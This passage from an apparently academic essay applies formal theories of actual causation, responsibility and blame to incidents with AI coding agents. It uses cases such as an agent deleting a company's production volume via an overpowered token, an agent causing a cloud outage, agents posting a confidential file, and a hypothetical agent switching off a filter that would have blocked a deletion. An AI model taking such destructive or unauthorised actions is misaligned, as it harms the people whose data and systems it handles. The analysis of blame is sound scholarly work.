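| Intervention | Held at its actual value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy does not throw, *ST* ← 0 | Nothing | *BH* = 1, so *BS* = 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, *ST* ← 0 | *BH* = 0 | *BS* = max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Billy does not throw, *BT* ← 0 | Any other variables | *BS* = 1 |

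In the second row, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's throw is not part of any cause. Saving the bottle requires changing Suzy's throw or her hit, and either change is enough if *BH* stays at 0. The minimality clause AC3 therefore rules out any cause that includes Billy's throw.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also find that Billy's throw is not a cause in this model, but for a different reason. They let the analyst suppose that Suzy did not throw, in which case Billy's throw would make the difference. But they also require the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and *BH* is set back to its actual value of 0. The bottle does not shatter in that case, so Billy's throw fails the test. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause under the modified definition. For this model it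 finds two, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

Suppose now that the two agents at PocketOS did not send their commands at the same instant, and that the first command reached Railway half a second before the second. The first command deletes the volume, and the second finds nothing to delete. Let *E*₁ = 1 if the first command deletes the volume and *E*₂ = 1 if the second deletes it while it is still there. The equations are the same as for the rocks:

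*E*₁ = *A*₁

*E*₂ = min(*A*₂, 1 − *E*₁)

*L* = max(*E*₁, *E*₂).

In the larger model, only the first agent's command is a cause of the loss. An investigator who knows only that both agents sent the command has to use the three-variable model, in which both commands get the same verdict. Railway's log would justify the larger model, and a half-second network delay could determine which agent's command counts as the cause.

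In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) build the same distinction into a system for auditing groups of AI agents. If either of two commands alone was enough to cause the harm, each gets a responsibility score of 1/2, but a command that never took effect gets 0.

A score of 0 does not mean the second agent is safe to use. It did exactly what the first agent did, so an engineer who repairs only the first will probably lose the data again. Courts may also hold the second agent partly responsible. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern think that standard legal practice would probably hold Billy partly responsible for the bottle.

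### Describing how it happened

The variables for the hits are easy to defend because one rock really did arrive first. But a modeller can add variables of the same form when there is no such fact. Take the two commands that arrived at the same instant, with *L* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂), and add one variable, *S*₂, which is 1 if the second command deletes the volume alone:

*S*₂ = min(1 − *A*₁, *A*₂)

*L* = max(*A*₁, *S*₂).

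These equations give the right outcome for every combination of commands. Since both agents sent the command, *S*₂ was 0. Holding it at 0 and setting *A*₁ to 0 gives *L* = 0, so the first command is now a cause by itself and the second is not part of any cause. If *S*₂ is replaced with a variable *S*₁ for the first command acting alone, the second command is a cause by itself and the first is not part of any cause. A third option is to include *S*₁, *S*₂ and a variable *S*₁₂ for the two commands acting together.

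| Variables added | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |
| *S*₂ only | Cause | Not a cause |
| *S*₁ only | Not a cause | Cause |
| *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₁₂ | Cause | Cause |

Halpern discusses the first, second and fourth of these models, using a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. He regards the changing verdict as a feature of his definition. A modeller who adds only *S*₂ is interested in whether the first command was the cause, and the verdict reflects that interest. This is reasonable for an analyst working alone, but in a dispute between the agents' makers, the second agent's maker could clear itself just by proposing *S*₂. The other side should ask why the model has no *S*₁. The equations at least make that omission easy to see.

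Two descriptions of a mechanism can share one equation and still support different verdicts. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses the philosopher Brad Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches, which also works for AI classifiers. Suppose three classifiers check a payment, and each answers "allow", "block" or "refer". If at least two agree, the system decides without consulting a person. The first classifier answers "allow" and the other two answer "block", so the system decides alone. The first classifier's answer seems irrelevant to whether a person is consulted, since the other two agreed without it.

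With three classifiers and three possible answers, however, at least two classifiers agree exactly when some answer goes unused. Suppose the model has a variable for whether each answer is unused. Only "refer" was unused. If the first classifier had answered "refer", and we hold the variables for the other two answers at their actual values, no answer would count as unused and the system would have consulted a person. The first classifier's answer is therefore a cause. It is not a cause if the model instead has a variable for whether each answer received at least two votes, because "block" gets two votes from the other classifiers regardless of the first one's answer.

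Halpern thinks these are two different stories and that modellers need the extra variables to tell them apart. He accepts such variables even when nothing physical corresponds to them, but he says that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. For software, this suggests checking whether the program keeps track of the variable. An engineer can override a vote count if the program keeps one, but if no part of the program tracks unused answers, it is hard to say what intervening on "refer is unused" would mean.

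Splitting one variable into two can also create a cause. In another of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch does not count as a cause of its arrival. Suppose the model instead has two variables, one for whether the train is on the left track and one for whether it is on the right. The analyst can then hold "on the left track" at its actual value of 0 while supposing that the engineer did not flip the switch. In that scenario the train is on neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause.

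A company could make the same mistake about a program that sends each user's request to one of two identical servers. If both servers would have returned the same harmful answer, the choice of server made no difference, but it can still count as a cause in a model with a separate variable for each server. Halpern would rule out this kind of verdict with a normality ordering, since in the train example it is abnormal for the train to miss the left track when the switch points left. McDonald's requirement that mutually exclusive states belong in one variable would prevent the split.

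### Can the verdict settle?

Some restriction on new variables is necessary, because without one it would be easy to blame Billy. Halpern shows this by adding a variable *BH*₁ = *BT* to the five-variable model and changing the last equation to *BS* = max(*SH*, *BT*, *BH*₁). Billy's throw is now a cause, but only because the new model gives it another way to break the bottle. Halpern calls this cheating. The old model implied that the bottle would survive if neither rock hit it, and the new one contradicts that.

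A conservative extension adds variables without contradicting the old model. Formally, *M*′ is a conservative extension of *M* if it has the same exogenous variables and all of *M*'s endogenous variables, and if it meets one further condition. For every context *u*, every original variable *X* and every setting *w* of the other original variables *W*,

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*W* ← *w*](*X* = *x*) if and only if (*M*′, *u*) ⊨ [*W* ← *w*](*X* = *x*).

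The five-variable model of the rocks is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, because the bottle still shatters exactly when at least one of the children throws. Halpern proves that a model and its conservative extension give the same result for every intervention on the original variables. They can still give different causes, because causation under the Halpern-Pearl definition depends on whether holding *some* set of variables fixed reveals a dependence, and a larger model has more variables to hold fixed.

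One might hope that the verdict would settle down as the model grows. Halpern's Theorem 6.1 shows that it need not. He constructs an endless series of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which *A* = 1 alternates between being a cause of *B* = 1 and not being one. He uses the 2005 version of the definition. In the actual context, *A* and *B* are both 1, and the series begins like this:

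| Model | Variable added | Equation for *B* in the actual context | Is *A* = 1 a cause of *B* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*₀ | – | *B* = 1 | No |
| *M*₁ | *X*₁, which is actually 1 | *B* = 1 unless *A* = 0 and *X*₁ = 0 | Yes |
| *M*₂ | *Y*₁, with *Y*₁ = *X*₁ | *B* = 1 unless *A* = 0 and *X*₁ = *Y*₁ = 0, or *A* = 1 and *X*₁ ≠ *Y*₁ | No |

In *M*₀, changing *A* has no effect on *B*. In *M*₁, the 2005 version lets the analyst suppose that *X*₁ = 0. *B* is then 0 if *A* is 0 and 1 if *A* is 1, so *A* = 1 is a cause. In *M*₂, *A* still matters only if *X*₁ and *Y*₁ are both 0. But the definition also requires *B* to stay at 1 when *A* = 1, even if one of those two variables goes back to its actual value. If one does, *X*₁ and *Y*₁ differ and *B* becomes 0, so *A* = 1 is no longer a cause. Adding *X*₂ makes it a cause again, adding *Y*₂ means it is not, and so on.

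The modified definition does not prevent the alternation. In *M*₁, *A* = 1 and *X*₁ = 1 form a joint cause, because *B* changes only if both do. In *M*₂, *X*₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, because setting it to 0 while holding *Y*₁ at 1 makes *B* = 0. The pair is therefore no longer minimal, so *A* = 1 is no longer part of a cause.

The first step has a natural interpretation in the bodyguard example. If a model leaves out the assassin, the antidote has nothing to do with the victim's survival. Under the 2005 version, adding a variable for the assassin makes the antidote a cause, and adding the earlier variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison makes it a non-cause again. *Y*₁ has the same effect, but it is hard to think of anything real it could stand for, and the later steps look even more contrived.

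Halpern finds the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it causes trouble in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and learn later that the rock has to hit it. Causal judgments ought to change when people learn such things. Halpern argues that eventually the features left to discover matter only in very abnormal circumstances, because otherwise someone would have noticed them sooner.

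He extends this argument to a second result by adding a normality ordering, under which a witness world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. The larger model must keep the smaller one's comparisons with the actual world. It must also be abnormal for any new variable to take a value other than the one its equation gives in the actual context. Under these assumptions, a non-cause remains a non-cause in the larger model, unless it was a combination of events and part of it was already a cause (Theorem 6.3).

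Two corollaries limit the alternation. By Corollary 6.4, no such extension can make a single event a cause if it wasn't one already, though it can stop the event from being a cause. A combination of events can change from non-cause to cause and back, as Halpern shows with a vote recorded by two scanners, but by Corollary 6.5 it cannot change from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

Halpern admits that it is "quite a strong" assumption that a world is abnormal if its new variables depart from their values in the actual context. The normality ordering ranks worlds without regard to the context, so a world can differ from what happened without being abnormal. For example, Suzy and Billy both threw rocks, but a world in which neither throws is not abnormal. The assumption therefore implies that the new variables' actual values were normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable because the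 things nobody mentions usually have their expected values.

After an accident, the opposite is more likely, because investigators tend to add a variable when they discover that something was *not* as it should have been. Consider the PocketOS variant with two missing safeguards, the delay and the alert. Suppose the first model has a variable *D* for the delay but leaves the missing alert in the context. The data are lost with or without a delay, so the missing delay is not a cause. The investigator then adds *R* = 1 for an alert, with

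*L* = 1 − min(*D*, *R*).

This is a conservative extension, since without an alert the delay still makes no difference. But under the 2005 version, the investigator can now suppose that there was an alert, in which case the delay would have saved the data. The ordering does not exclude this, because a world with both safeguards is at least as normal as one with neither. Adding a variable for the *customer's* mistake has therefore made the host's missing delay a cause. Theorem 6.3 does not rule this out, because the new variable's actual value, no alert, was the abnormal one.

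### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern extend the 2001 version of the definition to give each factor a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that factor alone.

Suppose Mr B wins an election 11–0. If one voter switches, Mr B still wins 10–1. But if five others switch first, the vote is 6–5 and that voter can change the result. So *k* = 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his voters can change the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each has degree 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

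Adding variables can change the degree of responsibility as well as the verdict. In the three-variable model of the rocks, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2. In the five-variable model, Billy has degree 0 and Suzy has degree 1, because holding *BH* at its actual value does not count as a change. One could object that this requires supposing that Billy throws and misses, although he never misses. A modeller who rules out that possibility has to suppose instead that Billy did not throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. The modeller would face the same choice with the two agents, because giving the first agent degree 1 requires supposing that the second agent's command fails to delete a volume that is still there.

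In the PocketOS model, all four factors have degree 1, so the measure can't rank them. Each of the two missing safeguards has degree 1/2, because repairing one would help only if the other were repaired too. A fault that could do harm only in combination with three others therefore scores twice as high as a fault that was enough by itself. This scoring is useful to an engineer who wants to know which single repair would have prevented the loss, but it is a poor guide to blame.

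American tort law often rejects it too. Chockler and Halpern quote a principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease "just because another wrongdoer" also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, if Suzy and Billy together break a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

The values a variable can take also affect the degree of responsibility. In an example from Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support Mr B. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the eight votes decide the election and the second voter is not a cause. If they may split their votes, the first could split them 4–4, which would let the second decide the result. The second voter's degree therefore rises from 0 to 1/2, even though neither voter actually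 split their votes. It would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had a thousand.

The paper considers several other formulas, including one that uses the fraction of possible changes that would make a factor decisive. Three of the first voter's eight alternatives (giving Mr B three, four or five votes) make the second voter decisive, so the degree of responsibility is 3/8. There is some evidence that people judge responsibility by a procedure like 1/(*k* + 1), and later evidence that they also consider how many ways there are to make a factor decisive.

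### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. For blame, what the party knew also matters. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an action as its *expected* degree of responsibility. They list the situations the agent considered possible before acting, each consisting of a model and a context, and multiply the degree of responsibility in each by the probability the agent gave it:

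degree of blame = Σ Pr(*M*, *u*) × degree of responsibility in (*M*, *u*).

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. They know that only one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10.

This definition applies well to Crane's ignorance of what the token could do. If nobody at PocketOS thought it possible that the token could delete volumes, the company's degree of blame for storing it in a file is 0. But Chockler and Halpern also allow a lawyer to use the probabilities a party *should* have had. Suppose a careful company would have seen a 20 percent chance that the token could delete volumes, that an agent would find and use it, and that the other conditions for a loss would be in place.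 Storing the token has degree of responsibility 1 in that situation, so the degree of blame is 0.2. After the deletion, everyone knows what the token could do, and using that knowledge would raise the degree of blame to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these three states of knowledge.

The definition also covers cases where nobody can find out what caused the harm. Suppose that spraying a cornfield with insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. If he catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame, judged after the event, is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100 if the cold cost $300. The same calculation would apply if using AI coding agents raised a company's risk of an outage from 20 to 30 percent, provided the agents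 never prevented an outage.

Averaging over models deals with uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the token could delete volumes, by giving each rival hypothesis a probability. It doesn't solve the problem of choosing between the three-variable and five-variable models of the rocks. All the equations in both are true, so it would make no sense to give each model a 50 percent chance of being correct.

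### Counting one party's faults twice

Suppose two companies, A and B, each run an AI agent, and both agents post the same confidential file on public websites at the same moment. Either post is enough to make the file public. Let *P* = 1 if A's agent posts the file, *Q* = 1 if B's agent does, and *L* = 1 if the file becomes public. Then

*L* = max(*P*, *Q*),

and each company's fault has degree of responsibility 1/2.

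Now suppose B's agent posted the file on two sites. An investigator could still count this as one fault, "B's agent posted the file", or count each post separately:

*L* = max(*P*, *Q*₁, *Q*₂).

Two other faults must now be removed before any one of the three makes a difference, so *k* = 2 and every degree falls to 1/3. A's responsibility falls because the investigator counted B's conduct twice. B's responsibility also falls if it is measured by the highest degree among B's faults. With nine posts by B, every degree would be 1/10, so an agent could make its company look less responsible by leaking the file more often.

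Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid that last result because they always divide a fixed total among the faults. If the faults occur one at a time, a fault's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which that fault is the one that brings about the loss. When every fault is enough by itself to cause the loss, the first to occur always brings it about, so two faults receive 1/2 each and three receive 1/3 each.

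| How the investigator counts B's conduct | A's degree of responsibility | Degree of each fault by B | A's Shapley share | B's total Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two faults | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

B now loses what A gains. This might be fair if B's agent made two separate decisions to publish the file, but it is harder to defend if a single command uploaded the file to two sites.

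The formula 1/(*k* + 1) gives degree of responsibility 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and also to each of the winner's voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern mention Shapley values as a possible refinement that would separate the two cases. The only voter would still get 1, but each of the hundred would get 1/100, because the winner needs all hundred votes and each of these voters is equally likely to come last in a random ordering.

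However, Shapley values can miss preemption. They give Suzy and Billy 1/2 each when calculated from the two throws and the bottle, even though Billy's rock hit nothing. Adding variables for the hits does not help if the calculation still uses only who threw and whether the bottle shattered. Woydt and colleagues point out that Shapley values measure marginal contributions and do not identify the causes of a particular event.

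The effect of counting is even clearer for PocketOS, where every factor was necessary for the loss. With four factors, each gets 1/4. On Crane's account, Railway was responsible for three of them (the token's powers, the missing confirmation and the backups), so its total is 3/4. An investigator could also merge those three into one variable, which is 1 if none of Railway's protections prevented the loss. The investigator can also choose whether to include the stored key, *K*, as a further factor.

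| Variables in the model | The agent | Railway | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's three faults separate, no stored key | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Railway's three faults separate, stored key included | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Railway's three faults merged, no stored key | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Railway's three faults merged, stored key included | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All four models are correct if Crane's account of the afternoon is right, yet Railway's share ranges from a third to three quarters. The degree of responsibility does not vary, because every factor in each model is a but-for cause and so has degree 1.

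Merging each party's acts before calculating anything removes the effect of splitting them. In the case of the leaked file, let *Q* = max(*Q*₁, *Q*₂). Each company then has one variable, and both measures return to 1/2, however many sites B's agent used. Du and Chen use such a rule, grouping messages by author so that an agent can't change its score by splitting its output.

Merging variables also changes the analyst's question from what would have happened if B's agent had not made one particular post to what would have happened if it had posted nothing at all. The second question is usually better for dividing responsibility between companies, but an engineer who wants to know which of B's controls failed still needs the separate variables.

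A modeller can't always merge a party's acts into one variable. Suppose one agent gives an instruction, a second agent replies, and the first acts on the reply. A single variable for everything the first agent did would both affect the second agent's reply and depend on it, creating a loop, which these models cannot contain. The modeller could instead use a variable for how the first agent was set up to behave, but this would shift attention from what the agent did to whoever configured it.

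The investigator also has to decide which companies to count as one party. The PocketOS agent was Anysphere's Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude. Suppose the deletion needed both Claude's decision to send the command and Cursor's failure to block it. If Anthropic and Anysphere count separately, each of the four companies, including Railway and PocketOS, has a Shapley share of 1/4. If Anthropic and Anysphere count as one party, "the agent", there are three parties with a share of 1/3 each. Railway and PocketOS would therefore prefer Anthropic and Anysphere to be counted separately.

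The opposite problem arises when agents from different companies run on the same model. Suppose A's agent and B's agent both posted the confidential file because of the same flaw in a model both companies bought from one developer. With one variable per company, each post has degree of responsibility 1/2. Grouping the posts by developer puts them in a single variable. Setting that variable to 0 removes both posts and keeps the file private, so the developer's flaw is a but-for cause with degree 1.

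## Is there a right set of variables?

McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, gives two reasons why no model containing every variable could show what caused what without anybody having to choose. The opposing view is that the right set is all the variables, and that investigators leave some out because they lack time and data.

Some systems do not fit into a single model. McDonald uses an example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger (2014), a cylinder of gas at a constant temperature with a plunger on top. If someone locks the plunger, its position determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. If the plunger can move freely, the weight on top determines the pressure, the pressure affects the volume, and the volume determines where the plunger sits. Unlocking the plunger reverses the dependence between volume and pressure. A model of both cases would need each variable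 in the other's equation, which creates a loop. An AI coding agent with an approval setting may work similarly. A person's decision determines whether the agent acts when approval is on, but when it is off, what the agent does determines whether the person steps in.

A complete model would also contain far too many causes. McDonald imagines a car parked in a Seattle suburb in May 1932. It was physically possible for the car to travel through a wormhole to Wuhan instead and kill the first COVID-19 patient before the virus spread. A model that includes every physical possibility would therefore count parking the car as a direct cause of the pandemic. So even with unlimited time and data, somebody has to select variables and alternatives, and philosophers disagree about what should guide the selection.

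### A choice that people can defend

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the modeller's purposes guide the choice of variables, so the choice is partly subjective, although the equations are not. This view is appealing largely because it fits how investigators work. A traffic engineer and a psychologist can blame different things for the same crash, but each can still check the other's equations.

An opponent can also attack a causal model at a definite point, by arguing that an equation or a value is false, or that a missing variable would change the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock propose that new variables affect the verdict only if they change the model's "topology", the pattern of which variables depend on which, as McDonald reports in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*. For the Cost Explorer outage, a variable for the network signal that carried Kiro's command would only lengthen a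 chain. A variable for an engineer who was ready to send the same command would add a second route to the outage, so it could change the verdict.

The theory doesn't determine which side wins. A court could find two models accurate and still get a different verdict from each. Each party will also tend to choose variables that favor its own case. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply that courts already weigh reasons to decide questions that nobody can settle by measurement, such as what counts as reasonable care. That is a fair reply about courts, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that whether the agent's command caused the loss is a fact that doesn't depend on a judge's view of the arguments.

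### Which models are unfit?

Other theorists want rules that exclude some models before anyone argues about purposes. Nearly all of these theorists accept the three conditions from McDonald's account of accuracy. A variable's values must exclude each other (exclusivity) and cover every alternative (exhaustivity). Different variables must stand for things that have no logical, conceptual or part-whole connection (distinctness).

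Without distinctness, a model could represent such connections as causal. If a whole table is made of wood, then so is its left half, but the first fact does not cause the second. Likewise, an investigator can't use one variable for "the agent sent a command" and another for "the agent sent a delete command". Distinctness would probably also stop the maker of one of two agents from clearing itself by adding a variable for whether its agent's command deleted the volume alone. That command can't delete the volume alone if the other agent's command deletes it too, so the added variable is not distinct from one for the other agent's deletion.

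The conditions leave much open. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must cover the whole visible spectrum or only the colours that peppers can have. She also discusses a proposal to allow only intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of anything else. This would stop someone from claiming that Plato grieved because McDonald is "such that Socrates died". But it would also exclude Xanthippe's becoming a widow, which could well have made her sad. The proposal would be awkward for incident reports too, because a token's powers are too broad only in relation to some task.

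A model can meet all three conditions and still give the wrong verdict. The bodyguard's useless antidote and the two simultaneous delete commands fit the same equation, although the antidote did nothing. Blanchard and Schaffer say the antidote model lacks essential structure. McDonald objects that until they explain what makes structure essential, we can judge this only by the intuitions the theory is meant to explain.

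Her replacement is a rule she calls Evident Mediation. Suppose *X* affects *Z*, and we add a variable *W* that *X* affects and that affects *Z*. If *X* then drops out of the equation for *Z*, *W* fully mediates between them, and leaving it out does no harm. For example, if Suzy is the only one throwing, her throw matters only through whether her rock hits its target. If *X* stays in the equation for *Z* alongside *W*, then *W* only partially mediates. Whether the antidote neutralises any poison is a partial mediator, because the assassin's decision also affects the victim's survival by another route.

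Evident Mediation requires a model to include every variable that would partially mediate between two variables it already has. The rationale is that under definitions like Halpern and Pearl's, an analyst tests one route while holding another fixed, which is impossible if the model merges the two. The rule excludes the three-variable model of Suzy's and Billy's rocks, which omits whether Billy's rock hit its target, and the short antidote model. In both cases, the larger model gives the verdict most people expect, without any ranking of what is normal.

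A possible objection is that no finite model could satisfy the rule. A cue ball pockets the eight ball only if nothing blocks it and it does not explode or dissolve on the way, and each condition could have its own variable. McDonald replies that if there is no obstacle on the table, striking the cue ball has no effect on whether something blocks it, so the variable for blocking would not mediate between anything. The rule would require that variable only if the model already had one for an obstacle.

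It is harder to say how an investigator could know that no variable is missing. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the verdicts match our intuitions. She concedes that this is not ideal, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can insist that the model is incomplete, but she answers that they must then name the missing variable. This seems a sensible way to divide the work in a dispute between companies, because it turns a vague complaint that a model is too simple into a claim about an event that others can investigate.

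Still, Evident Mediation only requires adding variables that lie between two already in the model. The stored key doesn't lie between any two variables in the PocketOS model, so leaving it out breaks none of these rules. Although the rules can settle whether Billy's throw was a cause, they can't settle whether the model should treat PocketOS as a possible cause as well as a victim.

### Is one fit model enough?

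Several fit models of the same event may remain, with different results about what caused it. Most theorists say that one event caused another if at least one fit model has that result. Ned Hall, who devised the example of the rocks, requires every fit model to have it. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, points out that the usual rule makes it easy to show that something was a cause but hard to show that it was not, since ruling it out means checking every fit model. Hall's rule has the opposite effect, because a single fit model without that result is enough to show that something was not a cause.

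The rules can give very different results for the simultaneous delete commands. In the model without extra variables, the two commands are a joint cause of the loss. If the model adds a variable for one command acting alone but not for the other, the other command is the only cause.

| If all three models are fit | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| One model is enough | Cause | Cause |
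| All models must agree | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Under Hall's rule, neither command caused the deletion, the same implausible result as the but-for test gave. If distinctness excludes both extra variables, only the first model remains and the rules agree again. McDonald therefore regards the choice between the rules as a matter of convention. The usual rule requires fitness conditions that exclude models with spurious causes, while Hall's requires conditions that exclude models with spurious acquittals.

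That may be right for a finished theory, but nobody has one yet. Until someone does, a claimant will prefer the usual rule and a defendant will prefer Hall's. Under the usual rule, thinking of a new variable can add a cause to the list but never remove one, as long as the older models remain fit.

### A verdict that does not change with the model

If every correct model gave the same verdict, an investigator would need only one. In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) defines causation so that verdicts do not change when a modeller removes an inessential variable. Andreas and Günther defend a rival theory in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, but describe Gallow's as perhaps the current culmination of the counterfactual approach.

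The 2018 draft describes two kinds of inessential variable. A background factor, such as oxygen when someone strikes a match, is inessential if every remaining equation can still produce all the values of its variable after we fix the factor at its actual value. A link in a chain is inessential if it depends on one variable and affects at most one other, with no direct connection between those two. The backup engineer in the Cost Explorer example is essential, because Kiro's command affects the outage both directly and through what the engineer does.

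Gallow starts from production, which he thinks lies at the heart of our idea of causation. One event produces another if a chain of abnormal, or "deviant", events connects them, each depending on the one before. An event is deviant if it departs from the default state, as when a neuron fires instead of staying dormant. But whether one event produces another can depend on the model. Suppose an agent switches off a filter that would have blocked a deletion. Let *S* = 1 if the agent switches off the filter, *F* = 1 if the filter blocks the deletion, and *L* = 1 if the data are lost. Then

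*F* = 1 − *S*

*L* = 1 − *F*.

On the day, *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and *L* = 1. A filter that blocks nothing is in its default state, so the chain passes through a normal event and the agent does not count as producing the loss. But *F* is inessential, and if we leave it out, the equations reduce to *L* = *S* and the agent does count as producing the loss.

Gallow removes this inconsistency by weakening production. Only the first and last events in the chain now need to be deviant, with extra conditions for routes that split and rejoin. Switching off the filter then counts as a cause in both models. He supports this change with Schaffer's argument that even pulling a trigger often works by removing something that was holding a process back. We blame a gunman without finding out how the gun works, so a notion of causation used for blame shouldn't depend on such details.

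One drawback of Gallow's theory is that it needs a list of which states are default and which are deviant. Gallow acknowledges that any theory using this distinction is incomplete without an independent account of it, and he avoids the problem by working with simple neurons. Incident investigators can't avoid it, so if they adopt his theory to escape arguments about variables, they will have to argue about norms instead. For example, they would have to decide whether the missing confirmation prompt at Railway was a deviant state, or the default because most cloud providers lack one too.

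Gallow also has to decide how to treat omissions. If causation is only weakened production, a normal omission is never a cause, even if the outcome depended on it. This gives a good result for the neighbour who never promised to water the flowers, but it means that a but-for cause may not count as a cause. Gallow could also count every but-for dependence as causation, but then the innocent neighbour becomes a cause again. He leaves open how much dependence to include, because the theory is model-invariant whatever he chooses. When two simultaneous commands overdetermine a loss, he is inclined to say that they caused it jointly and not individually, but he lets readers decide otherwise.

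The guarantee's most important limitation for the question of blame is that it covers only models that already contain both events. It therefore doesn't help with the stored key, which some models of the PocketOS deletion omit. It also doesn't cover changes to a variable's range, such as adding or removing 10 m/s as a possible speed of the car. McDonald notes that Gallow does not explain how to tell whether the model we start with omits something essential.

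### Causation relative to possibilities

McDonald herself thinks it is a mistake to look for a single verdict. Her view, which she calls causal relativism, is that one event causes another only relative to a modal profile, the set of possibilities under consideration. Similarly, a passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, and there is no further question about how fast the passenger is *really* moving.

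McDonald separates two things people often mean by "objective". She uses "realism" for the claim that causal facts are independent of our minds and language, and "objectivity" for the claim that each causal question has a single determinate answer. She gives up objectivity to keep realism. In her view, we choose which possibilities to consider, but after that "it is in no sense up to us what causes what". She thinks this is better than Halpern and Hitchcock's use of norms, which makes the causes themselves depend partly on human conventions.

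But a court that has to order somebody to pay can't stop at "yes relative to these possibilities, no relative to those". McDonald replies that some modal profiles are more useful than others. She cites evidence that people prefer causal relations that hold in many situations and don't require keeping track of unusual background facts. The claim that a budget meeting caused an outage depends on one engineer's calendar, whereas the claim that a skipped review caused it would hold on most days. An investigator therefore has a practical reason to report the skipped review.

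Preferring relations that hold widely works well for such odd cases, but less well when each side has a sensible comparison. Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver at the same speed, while NHTSA's question suggests a comparison with a slower car. Both comparisons would apply on thousands of streets, so this preference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Relativity also has a practical defence. James Woodward and other interventionist philosophers value causal claims because people can use them to change outcomes. An Amazon manager who can't retrain Kiro can still narrow a role's permissions, while Kiro's developers can retrain it but don't control every customer's permissions. A model is most useful to each of them if it includes the variables they can change, so a single correct list would serve neither very well.

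This is a good reason to use different models when preventing failures, but not when assigning blame for them. Someone trying to prevent the next outage has an incentive to list the factors they control, while someone trying to avoid blame for the last one has an incentive to list the factors others control.

### Definitions that need less of a model

If choosing variables causes the problem, a definition that doesn't need them might solve it. Halpern and Pass generalize the Halpern-Pearl definition so that it applies wherever we can say what would have happened otherwise, even without variables and equations. Roughly, *A* caused *B* if both occurred and there is some fact *C* such that, if *A* had not occurred but *C* had still been true, *B* would not have occurred. We can then ask about causes that are awkward to represent with variables, such as beliefs or the fact that one agent or another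 acted.

However, the definition can't allow us to hold just any true fact fixed. Suppose someone in Oslo drank coffee on the morning of the PocketOS deletion. It is then true that either this person drank coffee or PocketOS kept its data. If we hold that either-or fact fixed and suppose the person did not drink coffee, it follows that PocketOS kept its data. The coffee would therefore be a cause of the loss, and by the same reasoning any event would be a cause of any other. To prevent this, somebody must limit which facts an analyst may hold fixed. In an ordinary causal model, the list of variables sets that limit. Without variables, somebody must choose the permitted facts directly.

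Andreas and Günther (2021), in *Difference-Making Causation*, use models that keep all the equations relating the events but may leave open which events occurred. One event causes another if some such model leaves open whether either event occurred, and the first makes a difference in that model to whether the second occurs. Their later analysis (Andreas and Günther 2022) handles overdetermination with a model that contains no information about which events occurred. In the case of the two agents, we would start with the equation *L* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) and assume nothing about who sent a command. If we then set *A*₁ to 1, the equation makes *L* equal to 1, so the first command is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. We never have to suppose that either agent did *not* act, which is the step that makes the but-for test fail.

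This is an elegant way to treat overdetermination, but the analyst still has to choose the variables. If one command reached Railway half a second before the other, the analyst has to add variables for what each command did when it arrived. The short equation alone can't be used to distinguish the agents under any definition, including those of Halpern and Pearl, Gallow, and Andreas and Günther.

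### The backup engineer

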